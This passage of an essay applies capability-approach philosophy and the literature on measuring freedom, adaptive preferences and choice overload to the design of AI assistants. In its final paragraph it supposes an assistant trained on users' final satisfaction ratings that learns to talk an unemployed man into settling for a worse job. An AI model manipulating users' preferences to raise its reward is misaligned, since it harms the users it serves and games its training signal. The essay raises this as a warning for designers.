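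Most people would want to give some weight to both the best option and the number of options. Foster shows that averaging the two can give erratic results. Suppose one menu has three options, the best of which scores 7, and another has four, the best of which scores 5. Their averages are 5 and 4.5. If we add the same new option, with a score of 8, to both menus, the averages become 6 and 6.5, and the ranking reverses. We could instead rank menus by their best option and use the number of options only to break ties, or the other way round. Whichever rule the makers of a system choose, they must decide how many mediocre options, if any, can make up for the lack of a good one.

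These rules also depend on what the person wants now, which may result from having had few options in the past. Some economists therefore use all the preferences a reasonable person might have. In Foster's version, which he calls effective freedom, A offers at least as much freedom as B if the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B under every one of these preferences. Jill gains freedom from having teaching as well as engineering on her menu, because a reasonable person could prefer to teach. The idea resembles Kreps's account of someone unsure what she will want, but it doesn't require probabilities.

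The more preferences we count as reasonable, the fewer menus we can compare. With a single preference, effective freedom is the same as the best-option rule, which ranks every pair of menus. If every possible ordering of the options is reasonable, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if it contains every option in the other. The assistant then can't rank a menu of two jobs near home against a menu of three jobs in another city.

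Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, examined a rule that can compare any two menus. An option is essential to a menu if removing it would reduce the person's freedom. One way to identify essential options is to ask whether a reasonable person might like them best. The rule combines the two menus, finds the essential options in the combined menu, and counts how many come from each original menu. If every option is always essential, the rule just counts the options in each menu.

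The rule can rank menus in a circle. Suppose one menu has three buses to the city, one the cheapest, one the fastest and one the most comfortable. A second menu has only a train on the same route, which is cheaper, faster and more comfortable than any of the buses. A third has two ferries, to two different islands. The rule ranks the buses above the ferries, by three essential options to two, and the ferries above the train, by two to one. But it ranks the train above the buses, by one to zero, because nobody has a reason to take a bus when the train is available. An assistant that always moved a user to the menu ranked as giving more freedom could keep moving her round this circle indefinitely.

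Somebody must also decide which preferences are reasonable. That decision determines whether a place in a monastery or an account with a betting site counts as adding to a user's freedom. If it excludes an unusual taste, options that serve only that taste will add nothing to the measure, however much the user wants them.

### Using diversity

In *A Theory of Diversity*, published in 2002, the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe proposed a measure that fits the case of the red car. It gives a weight to each attribute an option might have and adds up the weights of all the attributes found somewhere in the menu:

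D(A) = Σ λ(k), summed over every attribute k that at least one option in A has.

Here λ(k) is the weight of attribute k, which counts once however many options share it. Suppose that being a car has a weight of 5, being a train 5, being red 1 and being blue 1. Adding a red car to a menu with only a blue car raises the score from 6 to 7, because red is the only new attribute. Adding it to a menu with only a train raises the score from 5 to 11, because being a car is also new. If two washing powders share every attribute that has nonzero weight, offering both scores the same as offering one.

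A diversity measure depends mostly on which attributes we choose and how we weight them. Any two options differ in countless ways, and if we counted the colour of the packet, the second washing powder would add to freedom. We leave colour out, or give it a small weight, because it makes little difference to how anybody lives. This is a judgement about what matters in life, even though the formula doesn't include anyone's preferences. Diversity alone also doesn't answer Sen's objection, since three awful options can be very different from one another.

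### Carter's case for freedom as such

All of these repairs to simple counting depend on what the particular options are like. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter argued that freedom also has non-specific value, meaning value that does not depend on the value of the particular things we are free to do. He pointed out that if only particular options mattered, we could list the good ones and see who has them, and it would be pointless to ask how much freedom anyone has overall. Yet many people who care about freedom want to know how much of it people have overall.

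Carter argues that it makes sense to want more freedom without being able to say what it will be useful for. One of his reasons is that nobody knows which options will turn out to be valuable, and people discover new ways to live partly by trying things that looked unpromising. His measure covers the range of actions a person could physically perform and does not grade them by their worth. On this view, three awful options may offer as much freedom as three excellent ones, even though they are much worse to choose from.

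Many participants surveyed by Ferreira and colleagues seem to think similarly. When judging freedom, 68 per cent gave answers that best fitted counting or one of its close variants, but only 16 per cent did so when judging which plan was better overall. When comparing a plan with three mediocre hospitals to a plan with one excellent hospital, 68.5 per cent said the first gave more freedom, while 72.5 per cent said the second was better.

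Most participants placed some value on the extra freedom. At least once, 85 per cent preferred the plan they thought gave more freedom even though they considered its best hospital no better than the other plan's. They often did so when the additional hospital was worse on both ratings than one already covered, so they were probably not trying to keep useful options open.

This is good evidence that people distinguish the amount of freedom in a menu from its value, though some may have taken "freedom of choice" to mean the number of choices. It also suggests that a system built only to maximise freedom in this sense would often displease the people it serves. Its makers would still need to decide how much quality a person should give up for a longer menu.

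### Adjusting the balance between quality and range

*On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) includes that decision in the formula. They describe each option by its scores on several dimensions of a good life. An option adds nothing if another is at least as good on every dimension, so being able to hop to work on one leg adds nothing for someone who can walk there. They also think having one way to walk and one way to cycle offers more freedom than having ten ways to walk.

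Suppose there are two dimensions, which we can call pay and free time, each scored from 0 to 10. A job that scores 10 for pay and 3 for free time covers a rectangle 10 wide and 3 high, containing every combination that is no better than the job on either score. A menu covers all the ground covered by its jobs. The measure is

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, taken over all the ground that menu A covers.

The function v gives how valuable each combination is to the person, and φ sets how much weight the more valuable combinations get. If v is pay plus free time and φ leaves it unchanged, the job above scores 195, which is the area of its rectangle (30) times the average value inside it (6.5).

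The paper compares three menus of options. The job labels are this report's addition. The first menu has only the well-paid job. The second has eight middling jobs, ranging from one that scores 1 for pay and 8 for free time to one that scores 8 for pay and 1 for free time. The third has two contrasting jobs, one that scores 2 for pay and 10 for free time and another that scores 5 for each.

| Weighting | One well-paid job | Eight middling jobs | Two contrasting jobs |
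|---|---|---|---|
| φ = √v | 74.0 | **84.0** | 83.5 |
| φ = v | 195 | 204 | **210** |
| φ = v² | **1,540** | 1,302 | 1,476 |

The square root gives relatively more weight to modest combinations and ranks the eight jobs first, while the square favours the most valuable combinations and ranks the single well-paid job first. The jobs and the person's values are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the weighting alone. Fayard and colleagues regard φ as a description of the person's own attitude to freedom, and leave how to determine it to future work. Until that is worked out, the designers of a system that used this measure would in effect be deciding which menu ranks first.

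An option that scores 0 on either dimension adds nothing to the measure, however high it scores on the other. If a menu contains only a job that scores 1 for both pay and free time, adding one that scores 2 for pay and 0 for free time changes nothing, because a rectangle with no height has no area. This is odd, since some people would be glad to take the second job for a year.

### A questionnaire from health economics

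In practice, researchers seldom have a list of anybody's options. Health economists who want to know whether a treatment or service has improved people's capabilities usually ask the people themselves. One of the best-known instruments for this is the ICECAP-A, a short questionnaire for adults that Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published in 2012. They drew its content from interviews with members of the British public. It covers five attributes:

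- stability, or feeling settled and secure
- attachment, or having love, friendship and support
- autonomy, or being independent
- achievement, or being able to achieve and progress
- enjoyment, or having enjoyment and pleasure.

Each attribute has four levels, from full capability to none. For stability, for example, respondents say whether they are able to feel settled and secure in all, many, a few or none of the areas of their life. A table of weights converts each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers into a score between 0, for the lowest level on every attribute, and 1, for the highest.

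Flynn and colleagues estimated the British weights in 2015 from a survey of 413 people, using best-worst scaling. Respondents read descriptions of a life that gave one level for every attribute, and picked the best and the worst thing about each life. If people often pick "a lot of love, friendship and support" as the best thing and seldom pick complete independence, that level of love, friendship and support gets a higher value. Stability and attachment each accounted for about 22 per cent of the scale, and the other three attributes for about 18 per cent each. Moving up from the lowest level was worth more than moving up to the highest. The score therefore reflects what the public values on average, and somebody who cares far more about independence than about company gets the same weights as everyone else.

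The questions are worded in terms of capability, since respondents say what they "can" have or are "able to" do. A hermit who could easily have friends should therefore choose the top level for attachment, and a lonely man who has tried and failed to make any should choose a low one. People may not answer this way, though. A person's most obvious evidence that they can have friends is that they have some, and someone who has never tried to make friends may have little idea how it would go. Being able to enjoy life or feel secure is also hard to separate from actually doing so, because few people turn down security they could have. The answers probably reflect both capability and functioning, with functioning weighing more in some attributes than in others.

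The questionnaire also has a separate question for each attribute, so the score doesn't show when a person has to choose between them. The single parent who could either earn enough or look after her children, but not both, might truthfully report that she can achieve a lot and that she can have plenty of love and support. The score also doesn't show how many ways a person has of reaching a given level. If the assistant found the unemployed man three more jobs as good as one he had already been offered, all five of his answers could stay the same.

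## Which capabilities matter, and who decides

The ICECAP-A questionnaire covers five attributes, selected from everything a person might be able to do. Anyone who wants to widen people's options has to make a similar selection, because being able to kill or pollute is also a capability. Someone who shoots well, has the right contacts and lacks scruples has a real opportunity to become a hitman. An assistant instructed only to expand its users' capabilities would have as much reason to help him as to help someone looking for an ordinary job.

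Counting everybody's freedom at once will not settle every conflict between freedoms, so somebody has to decide which ones matter more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carter and Peter Vallentyne think that every capability should count in an ideal theory of justice. On that view, the hitman might get no help, since his victims would lose all their options. But most conflicts are less lopsided. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, points out that rich people's freedom to give large sums to political campaigns reduces what a poor person's vote is worth. Landowners' freedom to keep their estates can block land reform that would open up many options for the poor.

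At a public discussion in 2001, by Nussbaum's account, Sen said that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly. He compared it to male strength, which men can use to beat women. She replied that some freedoms are unjust by definition, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. Others are trivial, such as a motorcyclist's freedom to ride without a helmet. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to keep that freedom, and many citizens would pay little to keep their vote, but she thinks justice requires the vote and not the freedom to ride without a helmet. Asking what people would pay for a freedom therefore can't replace judging its importance.

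### Should "capability" mean something good?

Some writers settle which capabilities matter by defining a capability as an opportunity to do something valuable. Under this definition, a hitman's skills and contacts don't count as a capability, and an AI system could safely expand every capability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two main objections to this definition. First, the bad things a person can do affect how valuable their set of opportunities is, so we should not exclude them before assessing it. Second, researchers sometimes need to study bad capabilities. Someone investigating domestic violence, for example, wants to know whether husbands are in a position to commit it. Some capabilities are also hard to class as good or bad. Caring for a relative may be a joy for one woman and a burden for another, whose family expects her to do all of it.

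The neutral definition, which Robeyns also prefers, seems safer for designers. With the other definition, a team could write "expand users' capabilities" in its specification without noticing how much it had already ruled out. The practical difference is fairly small, though, because defenders of the neutral definition insist on it only for the general framework and treat selecting capabilities as a separate step.

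### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Nussbaum selects the capabilities herself, and *Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011) explains why she does not derive them from human nature alone. Adam Smith wrote that a lack of education left people "mutilated and deformed". We would not say this of a child whose upbringing had stifled her capacity for cruelty, even if that capacity is as natural as the capacity to learn. Nor would we say it of a child who never learned a trivial skill, such as whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head.

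Nussbaum asks what a life worthy of human dignity requires. She admits that dignity is a vague idea, and she explains it through its connections with ideas such as respect and agency. The concept still makes a practical difference. A child with a severe cognitive disability might be satisfied without much schooling, but Nussbaum thinks a society that leaves the child's mind undeveloped fails to respect the child's dignity.

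In outline, her ten central capabilities are:

1. **Life:** living to a normal age.
2. **Bodily health:** having good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. **Bodily integrity:** moving about freely, being safe from violence, and having choices about sex and reproduction.
4. **Senses, imagination and thought:** using one's mind with the benefit of an education and with freedom of expression and worship.
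5. **Emotions:** loving, grieving and forming attachments without crippling fear.
6. **Practical reason:** forming a view of what is good and thinking critically about how to plan one's life.
7. **Affiliation:** living with other people, caring about them, and having their respect as an equal.
8. **Other species:** living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. **Play:** laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
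10. **Control over one's environment:** taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

The threshold for each capability is an ample minimum. Nussbaum would have each country set its own thresholds at an ambitious but achievable level. For some capabilities, only equality is enough. For example, giving women half as many votes as men would be an insult, however much influence half a vote carried. Housing, however, may not need to be equal as long as everyone's is good enough. She leaves open how a just society should treat inequalities above the thresholds.

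A surplus of one capability cannot make up for a shortage of another. Someone who is comfortable, well fed and safe still has a claim against a government that denies her religious freedom. Sometimes a country seems unable to provide two of the capabilities at once, and Nussbaum calls this tragic because every available choice wrongs somebody. Her example is poor parents in India who keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages. An economist would ask how much schooling to give up for how much income, and Nussbaum would have the government also ask how to spare parents the choice. The state of Kerala did this with flexible school hours and a free midday meal that more than made up for the lost wages.

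An assistant advising one of these families can't provide school meals. It can tell the parents about a meal programme if there is one, but otherwise it has to help them choose, and a rule against trade-offs gives it little guidance. Nussbaum does allow governments to prioritise a capability that helps secure others, an idea she takes from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit. A loan allowed an Indian woman she calls Vasanti to stay away from a violent husband, earn a living and take part in politics. An assistant could use the same reasoning to decide what to help with first.

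### Could people with different beliefs accept the list?

Nussbaum thinks people with different religions and philosophies could support the same list of capabilities as political principles, each for their own reasons. She takes this idea from Rawls, who calls it an overlapping consensus. She offers the list for political purposes only and does not base it on any religious or metaphysical doctrine. She also keeps it short, open to revision and general enough for countries to apply it differently. For example, Germany and the United States could both protect free speech but set different limits on it.

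Nussbaum's main safeguard is that governments should secure capabilities and leave people to decide whether to use them. The Amish, for example, a Christian community in the United States, believe it is wrong to take part in politics. Compulsory voting would violate their beliefs, but she says they can still support everybody's right to vote.

Several critics, including Arneson, still find perfectionism here. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, also lists Séverine Deneulin among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Linda Barclay disputes Nussbaum's claim to be a political liberal, meaning someone who keeps political principles independent of any complete view of the good life.

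Sen and Nussbaum usually reply that they leave people free to choose because they aim at capabilities, not functionings. This answers someone who does not want to use a capability herself, but not someone who objects to other people having it. An Amish woman can live as her faith requires while her neighbours vote. But a father may believe that his daughters should never be in a position to question their faith or leave their community. He cannot keep the family life he thinks best if they acquire practical reason, the sixth capability on Nussbaum's list. Nussbaum would respect a life of religious obedience only if people have basic opportunities and a way out of it, and she accepts compulsory education for children. Many people will agree with her, but the father has no reason to regard these conditions as neutral.

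Nussbaum's remarks about freedom raise another difficulty. In 2003 she criticised Mill and the philosopher Joseph Raz for treating autonomy as good for everyone, because she thought this showed too little respect for people who do not prize it. But in 2011 she wrote that "freedom has intrinsic value" and that practical reason should run through all the other capabilities. She argues that a government that feeds people well but gives them no say over their own diet and health treats them like infants. Perhaps she means only that governments should value freedom in this way, and that people may value obedience in their private lives. But she also defends the ninth capability, play, as part of what makes a human life worthwhile, which is a claim about the good life that an objective-list theorist could make.

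Nussbaum also holds that the quality of the arguments for a capability matters more than the number of its supporters, because injustice can distort what people prefer. This protects the list from popular prejudice. It also means that she must justify the list mainly through the argument from dignity, since she would not drop a capability merely because many people rejected it.

Other critics, including Sen and Robeyns, object that a philosopher's list leaves too little for democratic debate to settle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rutger Claassen replies that this objection misunderstands the role of philosophy and the status of Nussbaum's proposal. A philosopher can offer a list as one citizen's contribution to a democratic decision, without claiming the authority to impose it. Nussbaum similarly offers hers as a basis for persuasion and leaves each state to put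 it into practice. For example, the United States does not recognise a fundamental right to healthcare. She thinks it should, and that saying so is part of public debate. This answers the worry about democracy well, but not the charge of perfectionism, since a citizen can also argue for an objective view of the good life.

Nussbaum's answer therefore brings back much of an objective list. On an objective-list theory of wellbeing, someone who never plays may have a worse life for it, even if she doesn't care for play. Nussbaum's political principles differ in that they require only that she be able to play.

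### Sen's case against a fixed list

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, objects to a single permanent list of capabilities that theorists choose without public discussion. He does not object to lists as such, and he has drawn up several. A capability missing from a single permanent list has zero weight for every purpose and in every society. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, warned against building a "mausoleum" for such a list.

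Part of Sen's reason is that people need lists for different purposes. He helped develop the Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries, and used a very short list because the index had to rely on available statistics. Social conditions also change. When India became independent in 1947, Sen argues, it could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and not worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made that capability important. Discussion can also reveal what people had overlooked. He credits feminist economists with showing the importance of freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier writers had hardly recognised.

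Sen would use public reasoning, by which he means open and informed discussion, both to select capabilities and to weigh them. He expects the weights to vary. Food should come first when people are dying of hunger, but shelter may deserve more weight where most people have enough to eat.

People can act together without agreeing on exact weights. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, four people value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four would prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health, because they all value a unit of health more than a unit of literacy. But they would disagree about giving up one unit of health for three of literacy. The first person would gain, since three units of literacy are worth 1.5 units of health to her, while the fourth would lose, since they are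 worth only 0.6 to him. An assistant serving all four could act on the first comparison without taking sides, but not on the second.

### What "reason to value" could mean

Khader and Kosko (2019), in *'Reason to Value'*, distinguish three readings of Sen's phrase "have reason to value". These readings, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lead to different instructions in practice.

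Suppose a woman who sews for a living cannot read and uses a voice assistant to run her business. She says she has thought about learning to read and does not see the value of it. The assistant's makers want it to expand the capabilities she has reason to value, and they must decide whether reading is one of them.

- On the **procedural autonomy** reading, a person has reason to value something if she has reasoned that it is valuable. This woman has considered reading and rejected it, so the assistant should drop the subject and help her with the sewing.
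- On the **process** reading, what counts is what she would value after proper reflection or public discussion. The assistant should make sure she knows what reading would allow her to do, and perhaps suggest that she talk to women who learned as adults, before it treats the matter as settled.
- On the **perfectionist** reading, she has reason to value reading if it is in fact valuable, whatever she thinks of it. The assistant should keep offering lessons, and its makers should count her inability to read as a shortfall, even if they leave her free to refuse.

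Sen's work partly supports more than one of these readings. He wants people's own values to count, but he also thinks people can be wrong about their own good, for example when they value smoking. Jansson discusses Sen's example of a woman who rejects education in a society that bans it for women, and asks how anyone could tell whether her view is an adaptation to the ban or her own.

The makers of the voice assistant can't programme it with the phrase alone, so they have to choose a reading. The first reading doesn't require an objective list, but the third does. Under the second, the result depends on what they count as proper reflection. The woman might keep her view after a few minutes' thought but change it after a year among friends who read.

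### Does public reasoning leave the content open?

Nussbaum worries that a procedure with no fixed content could produce any result. A majority might decide, after discussion, that girls need no schooling. She argues that Sen himself would not accept that result, since he has always treated health, education and political liberty as important everywhere.

Sen answers that a majority vote is not enough. A claim about capabilities has to survive open and informed discussion, so a repressive government's ignoring it is no evidence against it. He also thinks the discussion should include people from other countries, who may notice what local people take for granted. He suggests that outsiders could help judge the stoning of women for adultery in Afghanistan under the Taliban and the use of capital punishment in the United States.

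These conditions make a bad result less likely, but they also commit Sen's procedure to certain values in advance. Jansson argues that Sen treats deliberation as valuable before anyone has deliberated about it, and so must also value the capabilities people need to take part. These would presumably include some education, access to information and the freedom to speak without fear. Jansson adds that the procedure favours personal autonomy over other ways of deciding what is valuable, such as following tradition or religious authority. The father who wants his daughters never to question their faith would therefore object to Sen's procedure as well as to Nussbaum's list.

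Sen could accept much of this, since he says that some basic capabilities will appear on every society's list. His answer therefore also contains a short objective list, although he leaves more of the selection to the public and treats none of it as final. He says little about how the public discussion should work, which is a more practical problem. Jansson asks who should deliberate, where, and on whose initiative. Somebody has to settle these questions before the discussion starts, and their decisions could easily affect its outcome.

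There are more ways to select capabilities than adopting a philosopher's list or using a public procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byskov found at least 14 methods in the literature. Some researchers use whatever is practical, such as the data they already have. Others start from a basic value, as Nussbaum does with dignity and Elizabeth Anderson does with equal citizenship. Still others hold discussions or do open-ended research, as the interviews behind the ICECAP-A seem to have done. Many methods combine these approaches. For instance, a team could fix a few capabilities based on dignity and ask local people about the rest.

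### When a company makes the selection

An AI company with users in many countries lacks institutions that Nussbaum's answer depends on. She leaves the thresholds and detailed meaning of each capability to a country's constitution, legislature and courts, and observes that the world has no government accountable to everyone that could do the same. If the company has to decide whether helping a 16-year-old leave a strict religious home expands her options, it is settling a question that Nussbaum would leave to public institutions, and its users cannot vote it out. They may be able to switch to another assistant, but that helps little if its makers have decided the question the same way.

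A company also cannot claim that it is only proposing a list of capabilities, as Nussbaum can. Her list has no legal force until a state adopts it. If a company trains its assistant to promote certain capabilities, its selection takes effect wherever the assistant is available, as soon as it is released. If the company adapted its selection to each country's laws and customs, it would help keep women out of education where the authorities forbid them to study. Sen warns that respecting people from every part of the world is different from accepting the priorities of the groups that dominate their societies, particularly where those in power restrict information and debate.

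His approach suggests a more open way to choose the capabilities. The company could publish its list with its reasons, invite criticism from people in many countries, including people who do not use the product, and revise the list in response. This would be better than deciding in private, but the company would still choose whom to consult and whether to act on what they said.

Users' lack of say in which capabilities an assistant promotes would matter even if the list were excellent. Sen distinguishes people's opportunities from the fairness of the process that affects them, and holds that capabilities cannot fully account for that fairness. In his example, Natasha has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated her freedom. Users who had no say could make a similar, though much milder,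 complaint about an assistant that promotes just the capabilities they would have chosen. The company could partly address this complaint by letting each user see and change what the assistant tries to promote, but it would need to limit those changes so that a hitman, for example, could not add contract killing to the list.

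## When people choose badly or expect too little

An AI system designed to expand a user's options lets her decide what to do with them. That works badly if having more options makes her worse off, or if she ignores the new ones because she has learned not to want such things.

### Options that harm the person who has them

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that having a choice can harm a person whichever option they take. He therefore rejected the natural assumption that an extra option is harmless because anyone who doesn't want it can ignore it.

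One drawback of having more options is that choosing takes more time and effort. If an assistant sends an unemployed man forty vacancies instead of four, he has to spend an evening reading them, and the best of the forty may be barely better than the best of the four.

Having a choice also brings responsibility. Suppose a new blood test can tell a pregnant woman whether her child will have a genetic condition. If she declines it, people may hold her responsible and she may blame herself, which couldn't have happened before the test existed. She can't go back to having no choice, because refusing the test is itself a choice.

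Having an option can expose a person to pressure from others. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of the secret ballot. A voter who can prove how she voted can sell her vote, and her landlord can threaten to evict her unless she votes his way. Compulsory secrecy protects her by removing the option of proving how she voted. An assistant that could issue a certified record of its user's vote would give her another option but make it harder for her to vote as she liked.

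A defender of the capability approach has a good reply to the ballot case. The certified record shrinks the voter's capability set, even though it looks like an added option, because the landlord's threat means she can no longer both vote freely and keep her home. The reply works less well for the other two harms. The pregnant woman can still do everything she could before, except live without having had to decide. We could call that a lost functioning too, but if we describe every harm this way, the claim that more options are always better becomes true by definition.

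Dworkin's cases show that people are sometimes better off without an option, but not that people generally have too many. He also made a related point against Rawls, whose first principle of justice gives everyone the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. According to *Dworkin on choice*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, Dworkin replied that most people want less liberty than that, since they favour restrictions on things such as drugs and pollution. Similarly, the makers of an assistant can't assume that its users want as many options as possible.

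### The gambler who asks to be shut out

Some people deliberately restrict their later options, which is called self-binding. In Great Britain, for example, a free scheme called GAMSTOP lets people exclude themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they cannot cancel the exclusion early.

A system that tried to maximise the options of the gambler described earlier would have to decide when to count them. If she asks for the year-long block on a Monday, being able to do so is an extra option that day, but on Friday the block takes an option away. By the end of the month it may have saved her rent money, and with it many other options.

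The harder decision comes on Friday night, when she asks the assistant to lift the block. If the assistant always follows her latest request, she can't bind herself, but if it always follows her first, she may be stuck with a mistake, such as a filter that also blocks her bank. It seems reasonable for the assistant to consider whether the new request is the one she was guarding against. She asked for the block because she expected to want to bet, so her Monday instruction covers a request to bet on Friday but not a request to unblock her bank. A fixed end date and a waiting period of a few days would also help, since a craving is likely to pass sooner than a considered change of mind.

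An assistant that refuses her on Friday is enforcing a rule she made herself, unlike one that blocks betting sites without being asked, though the refusal still looks paternalistic. She chose both the rule and the later request, so respect for her choices does not settle which should prevail. The assistant's makers have to decide how much authority a person has over her later self.

### Do long menus put people off?

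Psychologists use the term "choice overload" for when more options make people less willing to choose or less happy with what they chose. The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store, with either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave shoppers who approached it a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 per cent of them used the coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one.

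In another of their experiments, people chose a chocolate from a selection of either 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but also found it harder and more frustrating. They rated the chocolate they picked at 5.5 out of 7, while those with 6 rated theirs at 6.3. Of the people who had seen 6 chocolates, 48 per cent accepted a box of chocolates instead of money for taking part, compared with 12 per cent of those who had seen 30.

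These results have not held up well as a general rule. Benjamin Scheibehenne repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket, with a sample of 504, and found practically no difference. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants in total. The small menus had 7 options on average and the large ones 34. The average effect was 0.02 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means the large menu did harm.

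The average effect was near zero, but the results varied more than chance would explain, so there may have been large effects in both directions. People who already knew the products, or knew what they wanted, tended to benefit from having more options. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that journal articles reported overload more often than unpublished studies did, so the published research probably overstates it.

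Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) were less dismissive of choice overload in a later meta-analysis, *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*. Across 99 observations from 7,202 people, they found that overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare, the task is difficult, people are unsure what they want, or they are mainly trying to save effort. Once they took these conditions into account, the overall effect of offering more options was significant. They also concluded that researchers can use satisfaction, regret, putting off a choice and switching afterwards as interchangeable measures of overload. McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, used a more detailed statistical model and found that the effect varies substantially with the measure.

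The usual test may also be too weak, because it detects overload only if people choose nothing, or stick with a default, more often when the menu is longer. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, point out that a longer menu should make people much more likely to find something they like. Suppose 12 per cent of shoppers would buy a jam from a display of six, and that liking one jam tells us nothing about liking another. Then about 40 per cent should buy from a display of 24. If only 15 per cent did, the long menu would be putting a lot of people off, but the usual test would find no overload.

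Their own experiment shows how this can happen. They asked 1,832 people to choose between amounts of money, each written in words as a sum of four numbers, and a default stated simply as 7 points. Only two of the twelve sums were worth more than 7. When shown all twelve, 22 per cent of people kept the default. On lists of one or two sums, people kept it 71 per cent of the time, so a comparison of averages shows no overload. But 55 of the 78 short lists contained nothing better than the default. On some of the others, people kept the default significantly less often than on the full list, which always included two better offers. Dean and colleagues deliberately chose a setting likely to cause overload, so the experiment shows that the standard test can miss overload but is weak evidence of how common it is.

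Studies outside the laboratory are also mixed. Natan (2025) found that adding options to a food delivery platform brought in new customers but made purchases less frequent. In *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025), 2,248 people each had £2.50 that they could give to British charities. Offering more charities raised donations by about 4p and made donors more satisfied, though it also tended to increase regret. Letting people split their money between charities raised donations by 23p, with no increase in regret. Yeganloo and colleagues take this as evidence that donors usually have too little choice, but they formed this interpretation after seeing the data. They also cite an Indonesian study in which people gave most when they could choose among three recipients, each with a photograph and a story, and less when there were eight or ten.

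I don't think this shows that an assistant should find people fewer options. Most of the experiments concern jam, chocolates and similar purchases, and a person choosing a career has more reason to put up with a tiring search. An assistant can also change the conditions that make overload likely. It can ask the unemployed man what he wants, compare forty vacancies for him, and show him four while keeping the rest available. That removes much of the burden without shrinking his capability set. But he may never look beyond the four, so the way the assistant's makers designed it to choose them will strongly influence what he does.

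### Preferences that shrink to fit

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster, a philosopher and social theorist, treated this as a model of adaptive preference. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, unlike that of someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with what she can have. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. If the fox wants the grapes again when somebody lowers the branch, he had adapted, whereas a fox who had tasted them and found them sour would still not want them.

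Sen argued against judging lives by happiness or satisfied desire because people adapt to hardship. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes beggars, landless labourers, overworked servants and subjugated housewives who come to terms with their situations because they have to endure them. He often cited a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did. A government that allocated medical care by these answers would have favoured the widowers, although widows were generally a deprived group in that society.

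The capability approach avoids this mistake by assessing what the widows can do. But if the widows choose for themselves, the same low expectations can affect their choices. Suppose the unemployed man has had two years of rejections and now says that he isn't the type to run a team. The assistant finds him a supervisor's job that he would probably get, but he doesn't apply. By the usual definition his capability set has grown, since he could have the job if he chose to, but his life hasn't changed.

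He may never have had a real opportunity, because a lack of confidence can be a personal conversion factor, like not knowing how to ride a bicycle. But if we treat every refusal as evidence of a missing capability, we can never accept that he chose to refuse. Perhaps he thought about managing people and decided that he would hate it.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) offers a more careful way to tell the difference. On her account, we should suspect a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that do not support flourishing, and she would probably change it in better ones. Suspicion is a reason to talk to her, but does not by itself entitle anyone to overrule her. Khader also warns that what looks like adaptation may be a bargain. A woman who gives the best food to her husband and sons may know that she is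 hungry and do it to keep their goodwill. An income of her own might change what she does, but telling her that her health matters would not.

The assistant could follow this advice with the unemployed man. It could ask what put him off, tell him how people with similar experience got on, and look for a small project he could lead before he commits himself. If his interest returns, he had probably adapted. If it doesn't, the assistant should at some point stop mentioning supervisors' jobs, since each reminder adds pressure. Khader accepts that her method still requires a view of basic flourishing. Her first condition might cover someone who turned down medical care, but it would not cover someone who turned down a second-best holiday.

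### When the system can change what people want

Influencing people's preferences is not always wrong. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as unjust. The programme changed what they wanted, and most people would think it helped them.

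An AI system can persuade people to settle for less, and its training may reward it for doing so. Suppose an unemployed man would rate a clerk's job at 4 and a supervisor's job at 9. An assistant could spend three months looking for a supervisor's job for him, with an even chance of success. If the search failed, he would take the clerk's job, so his expected rating is 6.5. Alternatively, the assistant could spend that time persuading him that clerical work suits him, so that he rates the clerk's job at 7. If developers train the assistant to get the highest final rating, it will learn to persuade him, even though he would originally have rated that outcome at 4.

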